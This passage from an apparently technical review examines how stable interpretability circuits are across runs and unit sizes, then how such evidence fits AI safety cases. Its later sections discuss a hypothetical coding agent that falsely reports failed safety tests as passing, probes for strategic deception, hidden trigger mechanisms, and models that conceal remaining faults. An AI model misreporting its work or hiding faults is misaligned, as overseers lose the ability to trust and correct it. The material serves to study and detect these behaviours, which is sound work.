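Even the word *edge* can refer to units of different sizes. *Circuit Condensation* counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small, while other studies count 32,491. Both counts are correct, but the smaller one treats each attention layer as having a single input, while the larger one separates the three inputs of each of the layer's 12 heads, giving 36 per layer. Each edge into an attention layer in the smaller count therefore becomes 36 edges in the larger one, so 870 edges become 31,320. The other 1,171 edges are the same in both.

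With EAP, the score of one of these coarse edges is the sum of the scores of the 36 fine edges inside it. Suppose each fine score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. What happens to the sum depends on how the scores vary:

- If they vary independently, the sum has a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 6. The relative noise falls from 100% to 17%.
- If they rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, the standard deviation is 36, and grouping doesn't help at all.

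If half of the means were −1 instead, the sum would average zero. The coarse edge would then probably drop out of the circuit in every run even though all 36 of its parts matter, much like the cancelling factors in the credit example. Grouping can therefore make a circuit more stable by averaging out noise or by hiding real effects, and the overlap alone doesn't show which.

### Comparing unit sizes within one study

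Comparing an edge circuit from one paper with a head circuit from another would mix up unit size with differences in model, task and method. A few studies report more than one unit size under otherwise similar conditions.

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), the most useful study, examines transformers that fill in a missing amino acid in a protein. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations, so a model can find the answer in the other copy. The team searched for the circuit that does this five times, each time on a new sample of 500 proteins. They kept enough attention heads and MLPs for a faithfulness of about 0.85, then kept only the most important neurons within those MLPs, aiming for about 0.80.

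They counted how many units appeared in at least four of the five circuits, out of all the units that appeared in any. If each run chose a fraction p of the units at random, the expected share would be

[5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵] / [1 − (1 − p)⁵]

The last column of the table applies this formula to the two models they studied, ESM-3 and ESM-C:

| Model and unit | Kept in an average run | In at least four of five runs | Expected by chance |
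|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3, heads | 158 of 1,152 (14%) | 149 of 180 (83%) | 0.3% |
| ESM-3, MLP blocks | 46 of 48 (96%) | 45 of 47 (96%) | 98% |
| ESM-3, neurons | 2.8% per layer | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) | 0.002% |
| ESM-C, heads | 109 of 648 (17%) | 102 of 124 (82%) | 0.6% |
| ESM-C, MLP blocks | 34 of 36 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 97% |
| ESM-C, neurons | 7.6% per layer | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) | 0.05% |

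The MLP blocks have the highest stability score, but it is no better than chance because each run kept nearly all of them. The only sign of real agreement is that one block in each model appeared in none of the five circuits, which would almost never happen by chance.

Heads recur more than neurons even after correcting for chance. In ESM-3, the corrected figures are about 83% for heads and 36% for neurons, and chance explains almost none of either uncorrected figure. Neurons do better relative to chance, since random selection would make fewer than one neuron recur, compared with about two heads. But an analyst who relies on a single run needs to know how much of that run's circuit will recur, and by that standard heads are clearly more stable.

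The 36% figure somewhat understates how consistently neurons recur. Every neuron that appears in even one run adds to the total of 9,461, so the percentage would tend to fall with more runs. A typical run kept roughly 5,300 neurons, and between half and two-thirds of them were among the 3,394 that recurred. For heads, the equivalent figure is about nine in ten.

Pomerants and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. They kept a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer, which may have forced some layers to include unimportant ones, and some neurons may matter only for particular proteins. The neurons that recurred were mostly the highest-ranked. The team normally corrupts a protein by replacing the amino acids in one copy of the repeated segment with similar ones. When they shuffled that copy instead, 83% of the neurons were the same.

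The only result reported for edges is how many a faithful circuit needs, which was 5.2% of the total in ESM-3, plus or minus 1.0 percentage point across runs. That spread is about 20% of the average, compared with about 11% for neurons and 5% for heads. This suggests that edge circuits were the least stable, but the difference in size between two circuits doesn't determine how many edges they share.

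### When an average is more stable than its parts

The coarser unit can also be a summary of the finer ones. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Each edge links two features from different layers that are active on the same prompts and point in similar directions. The method keeps the 30 edges most specific to a behavior, such as writing toxic text. It then averages the feature directions in each layer to get a steering vector, which it uses to suppress the behavior.

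When the team resampled the prompts with two seeds, the two sets of edges had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The two measures are on different scales, so these figures alone don't show that the vectors are much more stable than the edges.

Suppose two vectors are each the average of ten features at right angles to one another, and they share eight of those features. The Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67, while the cosine is 0.80. In general, a Jaccard index of J between the features gives a cosine of 2J / (1 + J), even if the features that differ have nothing in common. The table compares this value with the measured cosine. For the last two rows, the team instead compared random redraws with its original set of prompts.

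| Comparison | Edge overlap | Feature overlap | Cosine expected from shared features | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, two redraws | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, two redraws | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity, redraws and original | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy, redraws and original | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

In the first row, shared features account for all the similarity between the vectors. In the other three rows, the vectors are more alike than the shared features alone would make them, so the features that differ must point in similar directions. Supporters of coarse units expect this kind of result, in which the individual features change while their combined direction stays about the same. The steering effect was also nearly the same for both seeds.

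When the team contrasted sycophantic prompts with ordinary web text, the resulting vector had no useful effect on sycophancy, but its cosine with the original was still 0.35. The baseline for these cosines is therefore above zero, and a similarity of 0.77 is less impressive than it looks. The last two rows also show that two seeds can establish little. The edge overlap for sycophancy was 0.58 between the two redraws but only 0.22 between the redraws and the original prompts.

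The vector also contains less information than the circuit. It can steer the model away from toxic text, but it doesn't show which features the method found or how they connect across layers.

### Comparisons that remain incomplete

CircuitKIT can run the same method on whole components or on their individual channels and neurons, so researchers could use it to compare unit sizes directly. Seth and colleagues check the faithfulness of neuron-level circuits in one of their studies, but this doesn't test whether another run would find the same neurons.

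For component circuits, they report average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds, in six models and two tasks. They set the library's sparsity to 0.3, which in its pruning function means removing 30% of the components. If it means the same when finding circuits, each circuit kept 70% of the model, and random circuits would overlap by 0.54. On the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reported range would then be 0.57 to 0.82, still well above chance but no longer clearly better than the best edge circuits.

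The term "neuron" can also mean different things. By default, the CircuitKIT library defines an MLP neuron as one of the dimensions through which the MLP reads from and writes to the residual stream. Users must change a setting to score the hidden neurons, which is what most researchers mean by the term. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 768 such dimensions and 3,072 hidden neurons, so two studies of "neurons" in the same model could be using units of different sizes.

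*Circuit Condensation* corrects for chance but compares tasks rather than unit sizes. Its recipient circuits are more stable than its code-documentation circuits when overlap is reported as a multiple of chance, but less stable when it is reported on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper used only three seeds, and each run also trained its own small set of added weights, so the runs differed in the model as well as the analysis.

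Each study that reports more than one unit size has five or fewer runs. At least in the protein study, heads were more stable than neurons after correcting for chance. There is no comparable result for edges, and the figures for MLP blocks are nearly uninformative because the circuits included almost all of the blocks.

### An experiment on every unit size

A better test would use one model, one task and one scoring method for all the units. GPT-2 small and the recipient task would be a good choice because researchers already know them well. The prompts should follow a single template, so that differences between templates don't count as instability. The units would be:

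- the 12 layers, each scored by what it adds to the residual stream
- the 156 components
- the 2,041 coarse edges
- the 32,491 fine edges
- the 36,864 hidden neurons
- the features of one fixed set of SAEs, so that only the selection could change

Researchers would score every unit with CEAP on 100 bootstrap samples and 100 new datasets, then repeat this with ten times as many prompts. They could check the scores for layers and components by exact patching, which is feasible for so few units.

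They would then choose circuits in two ways. The first would keep the same share of units at every size, such as a quarter, so that chance overlap would be nearly equal across sizes. The second would keep whatever share is needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, which is closer to how people use circuits but requires a correction for chance. They would report both the Jaccard index and the agreement between full rankings, to separate real disagreement from small changes around the cutoff.

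Merging edges into components can make circuits look more alike, so it needs its own control. Researchers would list the components that each fine-edge circuit touches and compare the lists for every pair of circuits. They would then repeat the comparison with random sets of edges of the same size. If the random sets agreed almost as well, the stability of the component lists would come from the merging. Circuits for an unrelated task would provide a stricter baseline.

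Finally, each circuit would have to make testable predictions, such as how disabling one of its units changes the model's answers to new prompts. If component circuits were more stable than edge circuits after all these corrections and predicted the changes equally well, that would be strong evidence for coarse units. If the gap in stability closed with ten times as many prompts, the problem with fine units would mostly be a shortage of data. If component circuits were more stable but missed effects that edge circuits predicted, the choice would depend on whether those effects mattered for the question being studied.

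## Whether circuits that look different do the same work

Two circuits with few edges in common may still do the same job. Makou and colleagues tested this by finding 75 circuits for one simple task and checking how well each worked on the prompts used to find the others.

### Removing edges one at a time

EAP and its variants score every edge separately. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the method behind the 75 circuits, starts with the whole model and removes edges one by one, so each decision depends on the edges already gone. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced it to automate patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand. It works backward from the output:

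1. Take the next edge and give it its value from the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values too.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the predictions of what remains. It is 0 if they are identical.
3. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a range of years, and it recovered all five component types that researchers had earlier found by hand.

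This procedure can turn tiny differences in data into different circuits. Suppose either of two edges can carry the information a task needs, and τ is 0.0010. In one sample of prompts, removing the first edge worsens the metric by 0.0009, so ACDC drops it and must then keep the second. In another sample, removing the first edge worsens the metric by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps it and can drop the second. The two circuits differ even though the model works the same way on both samples.

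### Seventy-five circuits for copying

The task is to continue a repeated sequence. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. For example, if a prompt starts with "river table green paper stone *lamp*" and ends with "river table green paper stone", the model should predict *lamp*. The corrupted prompt replaces the second copy of the five words with random ones, so the sequence no longer repeats.

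The team tested whether models use different circuits for rare and common words. They sorted words into four bands by how often each appears in Pythia's training data, with each band spanning a roughly 3.5-fold range. All the words were lowercase single tokens, and every band had the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the four bands in proportion to the words' frequencies. For each of the five conditions, the team ran ACDC on three independently generated sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

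In the models above 70M parameters, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own condition. Deleting any one of the 75 circuits from the full model reduced its accuracy to at most 0.44%. The 70M model is a poor test case because it copies correctly only 30% to 67% of the time.

The circuits varied a lot in structure. In Pythia-70M, 68% to 73% of edges recurred in all three extractions for the same condition, but in Pythia-1.4B only 21% to 27% did. Word frequency explains little of this variation. In the 1.4B model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Both are far above the 0.014 expected by chance for circuits that contain 2.8% of the edges.

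### How well the circuits replace one another

A circuit found with one set of prompts was about as accurate on another set from the same band. The ratio of the two accuracies, averaged for each model, was between 0.99 and 1.02. The variation in edges therefore had almost no effect on average accuracy.

The team next tested the core of edges that appear in all five conditions. By itself, this core recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. In the models above 70M, including every edge that appears in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between this core and the complete circuits. Nearly all the useful structure is therefore shared by most of the conditions, but not by all of them.

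Another test is less convincing. The team added edges from one band's circuit to the core and measured the improvement on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, compared with 0.010 for random edges. But in all five models, the improvement equals the entire gap between the core and the complete circuit. This suggests that the test added all of the circuit's edges outside the core, including those that several bands share, although the team describes the added edges as found in a single condition. If so, good transfer is less surprising.

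Circuits with equal average accuracy can also differ on individual prompts. In the models above 70M, pairs of circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on 78% to 93% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. After correcting for chance, agreement was at most 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the circuits tend to fail on different prompts.

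Transfer also isn't equally good in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two more common bands of words scored 71.7% on the two rarer bands, about 11 points below the circuits found on those rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rare words are somewhat larger and contain most of the edges in the others. This overlap is consistent with a shared mechanism, but a smaller circuit that leaves out part of the mechanism can't fully replace a larger one.

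A transfer test also needs circuits that work on the prompts they were found on. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes transfer results for the recipient task in GPT-2, using circuits that keep 5% of the edges. A circuit found on prompts with one name order had a faithfulness of −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on the other. Such low scores can't show whether the two orders share a mechanism.

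### Two checks on the result

The first check was an interchange test on the full model. The team ran the model on a prompt from one band and replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. If the remaining layers process the two bands the same way, the model should output the second prompt's target word. In the models above 70M, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.004.

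This is weaker evidence than it appears. The team swapped activations at the layer where swaps worked best, which was the last layer in the three smallest models. By then, the residual stream at the swapped position completely determines the prediction, so the swap only exchanges one answer for another. In the two largest models, only two layers remained after the swap. The test also provides no evidence about individual circuits, because the team never ran one.

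The positive control is more informative because it tests whether the same procedure can detect two mechanisms that really are different. The team trained small four-layer transformers to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated which rule applied. Under the copying rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and output whatever followed it. Under the lookup rule, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and output the last token's fixed partner, memorized in training.

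Seven of ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the team checked that the rules used different parts of each model. Disabling the attention heads in the last three layers had to break copying but not lookup, and disabling the MLPs there had to do the reverse. Six models passed, and ACDC then gave these results for them:

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
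| Same rule, new prompts | 0.79 | Accuracy almost unchanged (ratio 0.999) |
| Different rules | 0.21 (0.14 expected from circuit size) | Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other |

The procedure can therefore detect a difference this clear. The seventh model failed the check because its lookup rule also used attention, so the control leaves out the harder case in which two mechanisms share components. That case seems more likely in a large pretrained model, where nobody designed the rules to be separate.

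### How a coarse test can pass an incomplete circuit

The measured accuracy of a circuit depends heavily on which edges the test keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges, while a source-level test also keeps the other edges that leave the same components. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation.

Consider a network with four nodes:

```
        +-----> B -----+
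        |              |
   A ---+              +---> Output
        |              |
        +- - -> C -----+

   solid line: edge selected by the search
   dashed line: edge missed by the search
```

A sends 1 to both B and C on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. B and C each pass on the number they receive, and the output is correct only if the two numbers add up to 2. Both routes are necessary, so a circuit without the edge from A to C is incomplete.

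| Test | B receives | C receives | Sum at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 | 2 | Correct |
| Edge-level | 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong |
| Source-level | 1 | 1 | 2 | Correct |

The edge-level test gives the missing edge its corrupted value, and the circuit fails. The source-level test restores the edge because A also sends a selected edge to B, so the circuit passes using a connection it doesn't include.

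In a real model, this help can extend to hundreds of edges. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers with 16 heads and one MLP each, and the study counts one incoming edge per pair of components. A head in the first layer can send to 17 components in each of the 23 later layers and to the output, which makes 392 edges, and selecting any one of them restores the other 391.

The effect on the core of edges that all five conditions share was correspondingly large:

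| Model | Complete circuit, edge-level | Shared core, edge-level | Shared core, source-level | Increase for the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.417 | 0.295 | 0.513 | 0.218 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.922 | 0.618 | 0.954 | 0.336 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.964 | 0.514 | 0.989 | 0.475 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.931 | 0.417 | 0.991 | 0.574 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.879 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.850 |

In every model, the core has higher accuracy on the source-level test than the complete circuit has on the edge-level test. For Pythia-1.4B, a core that gets only 12% of prompts right looks almost as good as the full model, which gets 98% right.

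The source-level test can show that a set of components is enough when all their outgoing connections work normally. It can't support the finer claim that the particular connections in a circuit diagram are enough, so someone who plans to cut or monitor those connections needs the stricter test.

Even the stricter test depends on how the analyst disables the other edges. When the team replaced those edges' activations with zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt, circuits in the three largest models got less than 1% of prompts right. Zeroing activations can break a model by itself, so the low accuracy may not be due to a fault in the circuits.

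### Backup heads and majority votes

Redundancy in the model may be one reason why different circuits work equally well. Makou and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others on the *Hydra effect*, in which disabling an important attention head causes other heads to contribute more. Earlier work on the recipient task in GPT-2 small found the same behavior in *backup heads*, which help copy the recipient's name after researchers disable the main name movers.

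Suppose a main head adds 5 to the score of the right name, while its backup adds nothing unless the main head is removed, and then adds 4.9. Removing the main head lowers the score by only 0.1, so ACDC may drop it and keep the backup. If ACDC tests the backup first, it drops the backup instead. Both circuits give the right answer, but the one with the backup describes a route that the model doesn't normally use. A monitor attached to the backup would detect almost nothing during ordinary use.

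Patching in both directions catches some kinds of redundancy. If two heads are active at the same time and either is sufficient, corrupting one of them in a clean run has little effect, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings back the answer, which reveals both heads. Restoring would still miss the dormant backup in the example, because the backup's clean activation adds nothing.

It isn't clear how much backup heads contributed to the differences among the 75 circuits. Since deleting any one circuit nearly eliminated copying, the model doesn't seem to have a second, completely separate circuit. The circuits may instead share a core and differ in parts that can substitute for one another. The shared core contains most of the heads that perform the usual copying steps, such as attending to the preceding token and finding an earlier match. To test for redundant routes directly, researchers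 would have to disable the differing parts of several circuits together and see whether copying fails only when all of them are gone.

For practical use, the team recommends a *majority-vote circuit*, which keeps the edges that appear in at least two of three extractions. This should remove much of the noise. Of the edges found in only one condition, 1% to 2% appeared in all three extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges shared by all five conditions.

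Voting can also remove something the model needs. Suppose three edges are interchangeable and each extraction keeps one of them at random. Three extractions will each keep a different edge 22% of the time (3! / 3³), and a majority vote then discards all three edges. With ten interchangeable edges, this happens 72% of the time. The weak performance of the core shared by all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B may be an extreme case of this. A majority-vote circuit therefore needs its own edge-level test, even if every circuit in the vote passed.

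### When the same output comes from different computations

Other work suggests that a model can produce identical text in different ways. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) studied language models that get stuck repeating themselves. The researchers gave Pythia models the beginnings of ordinary sentences and kept the ones that led to a loop. In one loop, the model wrote the same sentence about ruthenium complexes over and over. For each loop, they made a second prompt that presented the repeated text twice, which invites the model to copy it. Both prompts led to the same repeated words.

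The model was much more confident at first when the loop arose naturally. After the copying prompts, its confidence started low and rose as the repetitions accumulated. The heads that favored the next repeated word also differed. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12 in layer 8 strongly favored repetition after natural prompts but worked against it after copying prompts. Head 2 in layer 10 favored it only after copying prompts. Two other heads were active in both cases, but after natural prompts they peaked only after a couple of repetitions. The natural loop may therefore start through a different mechanism and later trigger the ordinary copying mechanism as well.

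The difference in confidence is direct evidence that the model processes the two prompts differently. The evidence from the heads is weaker. Mahaut and Franzon translated each head's output into word predictions, which shows which words the head makes more likely but not whether the model's final prediction depends on that head. A stronger test would disable each head with both kinds of prompt. If the two mechanisms are separate, disabling head 12 in layer 8 should disrupt natural loops much more than copied ones.

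Makou's team may have missed differences of this kind. ACDC keeps or removes an edge for all token positions at once, so two circuits could use the same edge at different places in the prompt and still appear to transfer well. In a rough check, the bands differed slightly in how the importance of shared edges was distributed across positions. The team also didn't look at features inside components, where Franco and colleagues found one name mover responding to different signals depending on word order.

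The one clear difference between rare and common words was when the models' predictions settled, which happened 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. The circuits showed the same delay for rare words, but the team couldn't identify its cause.

A second task, subject-verb agreement, gave similar results on a smaller set of tests. Edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits in only one model performed reliably better on the band used to find them, by about two percentage points. Both tasks are simple, every model belongs to the Pythia family, and Mahale found that differing circuits in GPT-2 small were not interchangeable, so neither result should serve as a general rule.

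### Extending the result to unusual inputs

Even a mild change in the inputs can expose differences between circuits. Makou and colleagues ran the circuits from their four main bands on a fifth band of still rarer words. On average, the circuits kept 85% to 100% of the accuracy of circuits found on the fifth band itself, depending on the model. But the worst result was 61% in Pythia-1.4B and 55% in Pythia-1B. The fifth band had only 97 words, and the team couldn't match them in length to the words in the other bands, so rarity may not be the only cause.

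Adding ordinary test prompts would help only up to a point. Each test set in the study had 225 prompts. If two circuits agreed on all 225, we could be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 1.3% of similar prompts. We would need about 300,000 prompts to be equally confident of detecting a disagreement that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, and they would have to resemble the ones the model will receive.

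Researchers could compare circuits more efficiently by taking several with equal test accuracy and searching for prompts that push their predictions as far apart as possible. They could start with prompts in which the same five words appear twice with different continuations, because the model could copy either continuation. Running the full model on each prompt would show which circuit, if any, still describes the model. Researchers could also train a model to stop copying when a rare trigger word appears, find circuits on prompts without the trigger, and test whether any of them predicts that the trigger stops the copying.

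A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a stronger standard that covers every input in a continuous region, not just a list of test points. With the parts outside the circuit fixed at chosen values, the circuit must satisfy

‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a distance ε of at least one chosen example. If two circuits meet this standard on the same region, their outputs can differ by at most 2δ anywhere in it. That would settle whether they are equivalent there, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

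The guarantee holds only within the region. For a language model, the region might include small changes to the vectors that represent the words in a known prompt. A prompt with an unfamiliar trigger phrase would probably lie outside it, and enlarging the region to include every such phrase would make the proof much harder.

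## Which units a safety case needs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes its claims explicit, including which inputs they cover. A proof about one region of inputs is enough if nobody makes claims about inputs outside it. Interpretability results can be part of the evidence, but which unit they should describe depends on the claim. A single direction may be enough for a detector but useless for showing that a model contains nothing dangerous.

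### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, and divides a safety case into three elements. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model can't carry out this attack". *Evidence* is a test result, a log or some other record that people can check. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

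The team sorts evidence into seven families. Interpretability results belong to the mechanistic family, which only six studies explicitly used, the fewest of any family. About 40 used tests of the system's behavior. For evidence of every kind, Lee and colleagues list quality criteria that many safety cases leave unstated. Three of them bear directly on the choice of unit:

- *Coverage*: how many of the relevant inputs, and how much of the model's computation, the explanation accounts for.
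- *Independence*: whether two pieces of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. Two circuits found with the same prompts and scoring method share any errors in them.
- *Reproducibility*: whether someone who repeats the analysis reaches the same conclusion.

Reproducibility is the closest to stability, but only the conclusion has to recur. Two runs can find different circuits that support the same claim. A fixed standard, such as an average overlap of 0.8, may therefore be stricter than a claim requires or irrelevant to it.

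A fictional company from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), makes a useful example. RobotCorp builds robots that work alongside people, and it wants an AI coding agent to write some of their software. Suppose an earlier version of the agent sometimes reported that safety tests had passed when they had failed, and that rerunning every test would be too slow. RobotCorp or its supplier might then make four claims:

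| Claim | Unit it needs | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A detector flags false test reports | One direction | The flags, on new code and new wordings |
| An edit has removed the mechanism behind the false reports | Every part that can do the job, including substitutes | The absence of false reports, after rewording and after a new search of the edited model |
| No harmful mechanism remains | Fine units that together explain nearly everything | Stability can't establish this |
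| The evidence carries over to an updated model | A role, whose location someone finds again | The results of the same tests on both models |

### A detector flags a stated behavior

The detector could be a reading vector fitted to the agent's activations on true and false reports. Nobody has to know which heads or neurons produce the direction, because the claim is only that the detector responds to false reports. People can check this by rerunning the tests for a sample of reports.

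The sample has to differ from the examples used to fit the detector, and should include other programming languages, kinds of test and ways of wording a report. It also needs honest reports that mention failures or dishonesty, because the direction may correlate with the topic rather than the behavior. If the detector catches 300 out of 300 new false reports, RobotCorp can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of similar ones.

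If two samples of training data gave directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.8, the claim would still hold as long as both directions flagged the same reports. But a direction that was identical for every sample would be no use if it worked only for Python code. An agent might represent false reports differently in different programming languages, much as GPT-2 small's name mover receives different signals for different word orders. The test on new inputs would reveal that problem even if nobody knew the cause.

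The alarms are also less useful when the behavior is rare. Suppose the detector catches 95% of false reports and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. If 10,000 of a million reports are false, it raises 9,500 correct alarms and 9,900 wrong ones, so about half are right. If only 10 are false, the same detector catches nine or ten of them but also raises about 10,000 wrong alarms, so someone has to check about a thousand alarms to find one false report.

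### An edit has removed a mechanism

If the supplier edits the agent and the false reports stop, the supplier might make what Lee and colleagues call a root-cause argument, which identifies the cause of a failure and shows that a fix removes it. In their example, a risk-management system kept crashing. Engineers considered a memory leak, corrupted data and overheating as possible causes. They confirmed the leak and repaired it, and the crashes stopped.

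The same pattern is less convincing for a neural network, because the behavior can stop while much of the mechanism remains. The edit may block only the wordings that the supplier tested. The network may also have a backup mechanism that those tests didn't activate. In Yavuz's study, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could often each change the answer to the same question. Editing one set might leave the other able to perform the same function.

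The supplier therefore needs units small enough to separate the mechanism from the rest of the model, and a list that includes the substitutes. A majority vote across runs could drop the substitutes, so an edit is safer if it starts with every edge that appears in *any* run.

In the earlier example, where each run keeps one of three interchangeable edges at random, ten runs would together find all three about 95% of the time:

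1 − 3 × (2/3)¹⁰ + 3 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

Here, instability between runs is useful because it reveals parts that a single run would have missed. But the longer list also includes edges with no role in the behavior, and removing those may damage other abilities. The supplier can test each doubtful edge before deciding whether to keep it. If the edit targets particular connections, the supplier also needs an edge-level faithfulness test, because a source-level score can include connections that the edit doesn't change.

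After the edit, the supplier should search the edited model again, with new prompts and a different method. It could also briefly retrain the model on a few examples of false test reports. If the model starts making false reports again much sooner than a comparable model that never made any would learn to from the same examples, part of the mechanism has probably survived. Passing these checks would make the claim credible for false test reports, but would provide little evidence about other harmful mechanisms.

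### No harmful mechanism remains

The most direct way to support this claim is *enumerative safety*, which means listing everything the model can represent or do and checking that nothing on the list is dangerous. This is difficult because the list has to be almost complete.

Suppose an account explains the agent's answers on 99% of a million prompts, meaning that the explained parts give the right answer by themselves. That leaves 10,000 prompts unexplained. If a harmful mechanism responds to a trigger that occurs in one prompt per 100,000, only 10 of the million prompts contain the trigger.

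| Coverage | Unexplained prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 10 |
| 99.999% | 10 | 10 |

Even in the last row, every prompt with the trigger could be among the unexplained ones. The gaps probably don't fall at random, because SAE training and most circuit searches reward average accuracy, which barely improves when they explain something that happens 10 times in a million. If the gaps did fall at random, missing all 10 prompts would be extremely unlikely, and at 99% coverage the account would explain about 9.9 of them on average.

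A smaller sample might not contain the trigger. The chance of that is about 37% for 100,000 prompts and 90% for 10,000. These figures also assume that the sample resembles what the agent will see in use.

The third claim needs both near-complete coverage and units fine enough to distinguish a harmful mechanism from the harmless ones around it. Coarse units make high coverage easy to get, but an explanation like "the whole model does it" does not rule out any harmful mechanism.

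Stability across runs doesn't make up for incomplete coverage. Five runs could leave the same 10,000 prompts unexplained and agree perfectly about everything else. Pooling SAEs might even reduce coverage by discarding features for rare cases.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one run's list of features may be incomplete. Ecologists use a similar idea to estimate animal populations, by catching animals twice and counting how many they caught both times. Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs for Llama 3 8B had 131,000 features each and shared 30% of them. If both runs had drawn at random from one fixed list, that list would contain about 437,000 features (131,000 / 0.30), and each run would have found less than a third of them.

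This is only a rough illustration. Rare features are harder to find than common ones, which makes the estimate too low. Basis ambiguity makes it too high, because two runs can differ even when neither has missed anything. Even if the runs agreed perfectly, they could all have missed the same feature.

### Whether interpretability can rule out deception

An *understanding-based* safety case relies on knowing how a model works inside, rather than on how it behaves in tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind judged that interpretability was still far from providing the confidence such a case would need.

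Neel Nanda, who runs the company's mechanistic interpretability team, has drawn a similar conclusion about deception. He used to accept a common argument for interpretability, which is that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. He now thinks this holds interpretability to a lower standard than behavioral tests. The internal methods have serious gaps too, even if the model makes no attempt to hide anything:

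- SAEs and similar tools reconstruct activations imperfectly, and researchers can misread the features they do find.
- Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a large model, so researchers can measure progress only indirectly.
- Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure.
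- It isn't clear how much of a model someone would have to understand before ruling deception out. It might be 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

The last point matters most for the third claim. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned, since one good example could be enough. Failing to find an example is only weak evidence that the model is aligned. He also makes an exception for research by large numbers of advanced AI systems, which he doesn't feel able to predict.

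One reply is that incomplete understanding could still be enough for safety. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. This would turn a safety problem into a loss of performance. The loss could be large, though, as it was when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the important subcomponents of their small model. Nanda adds that an explained part may carry unexplained information. An SAE feature labeled "punctuation" also has an exact activation value, and later layers might use that value for something the label doesn't mention.

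Others reply that nobody needs a complete list. On this view, a nearly aligned model will tend either to conceal its remaining faults or to help correct them, so it would be enough to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. A coarse direction might measure that, but only for fairly common deception, because ten deceptive answers in a million change the average rate by just a thousandth of a percentage point.

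Detectors have also done well in some tests. Apollo Research, a safety organization, used a linear probe, which reads a single direction, to detect strategic deception 95% to 99% of the time. Nanda says he would be shocked if probes got above 99% on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models, although they might within a well-studied domain. Apollo's results support the first claim because they show that a probe often recognizes the tested kinds of deception, but they don't show whether the model has other kinds.

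### The evidence carries over to an updated model

RobotCorp's supplier will eventually release a new version of the agent, perhaps without notice. Lee and colleagues point out that companies that build on someone else's model can't freeze the version they tested. The easiest argument will then be an analogy, that the old version was safe and the new one is similar.

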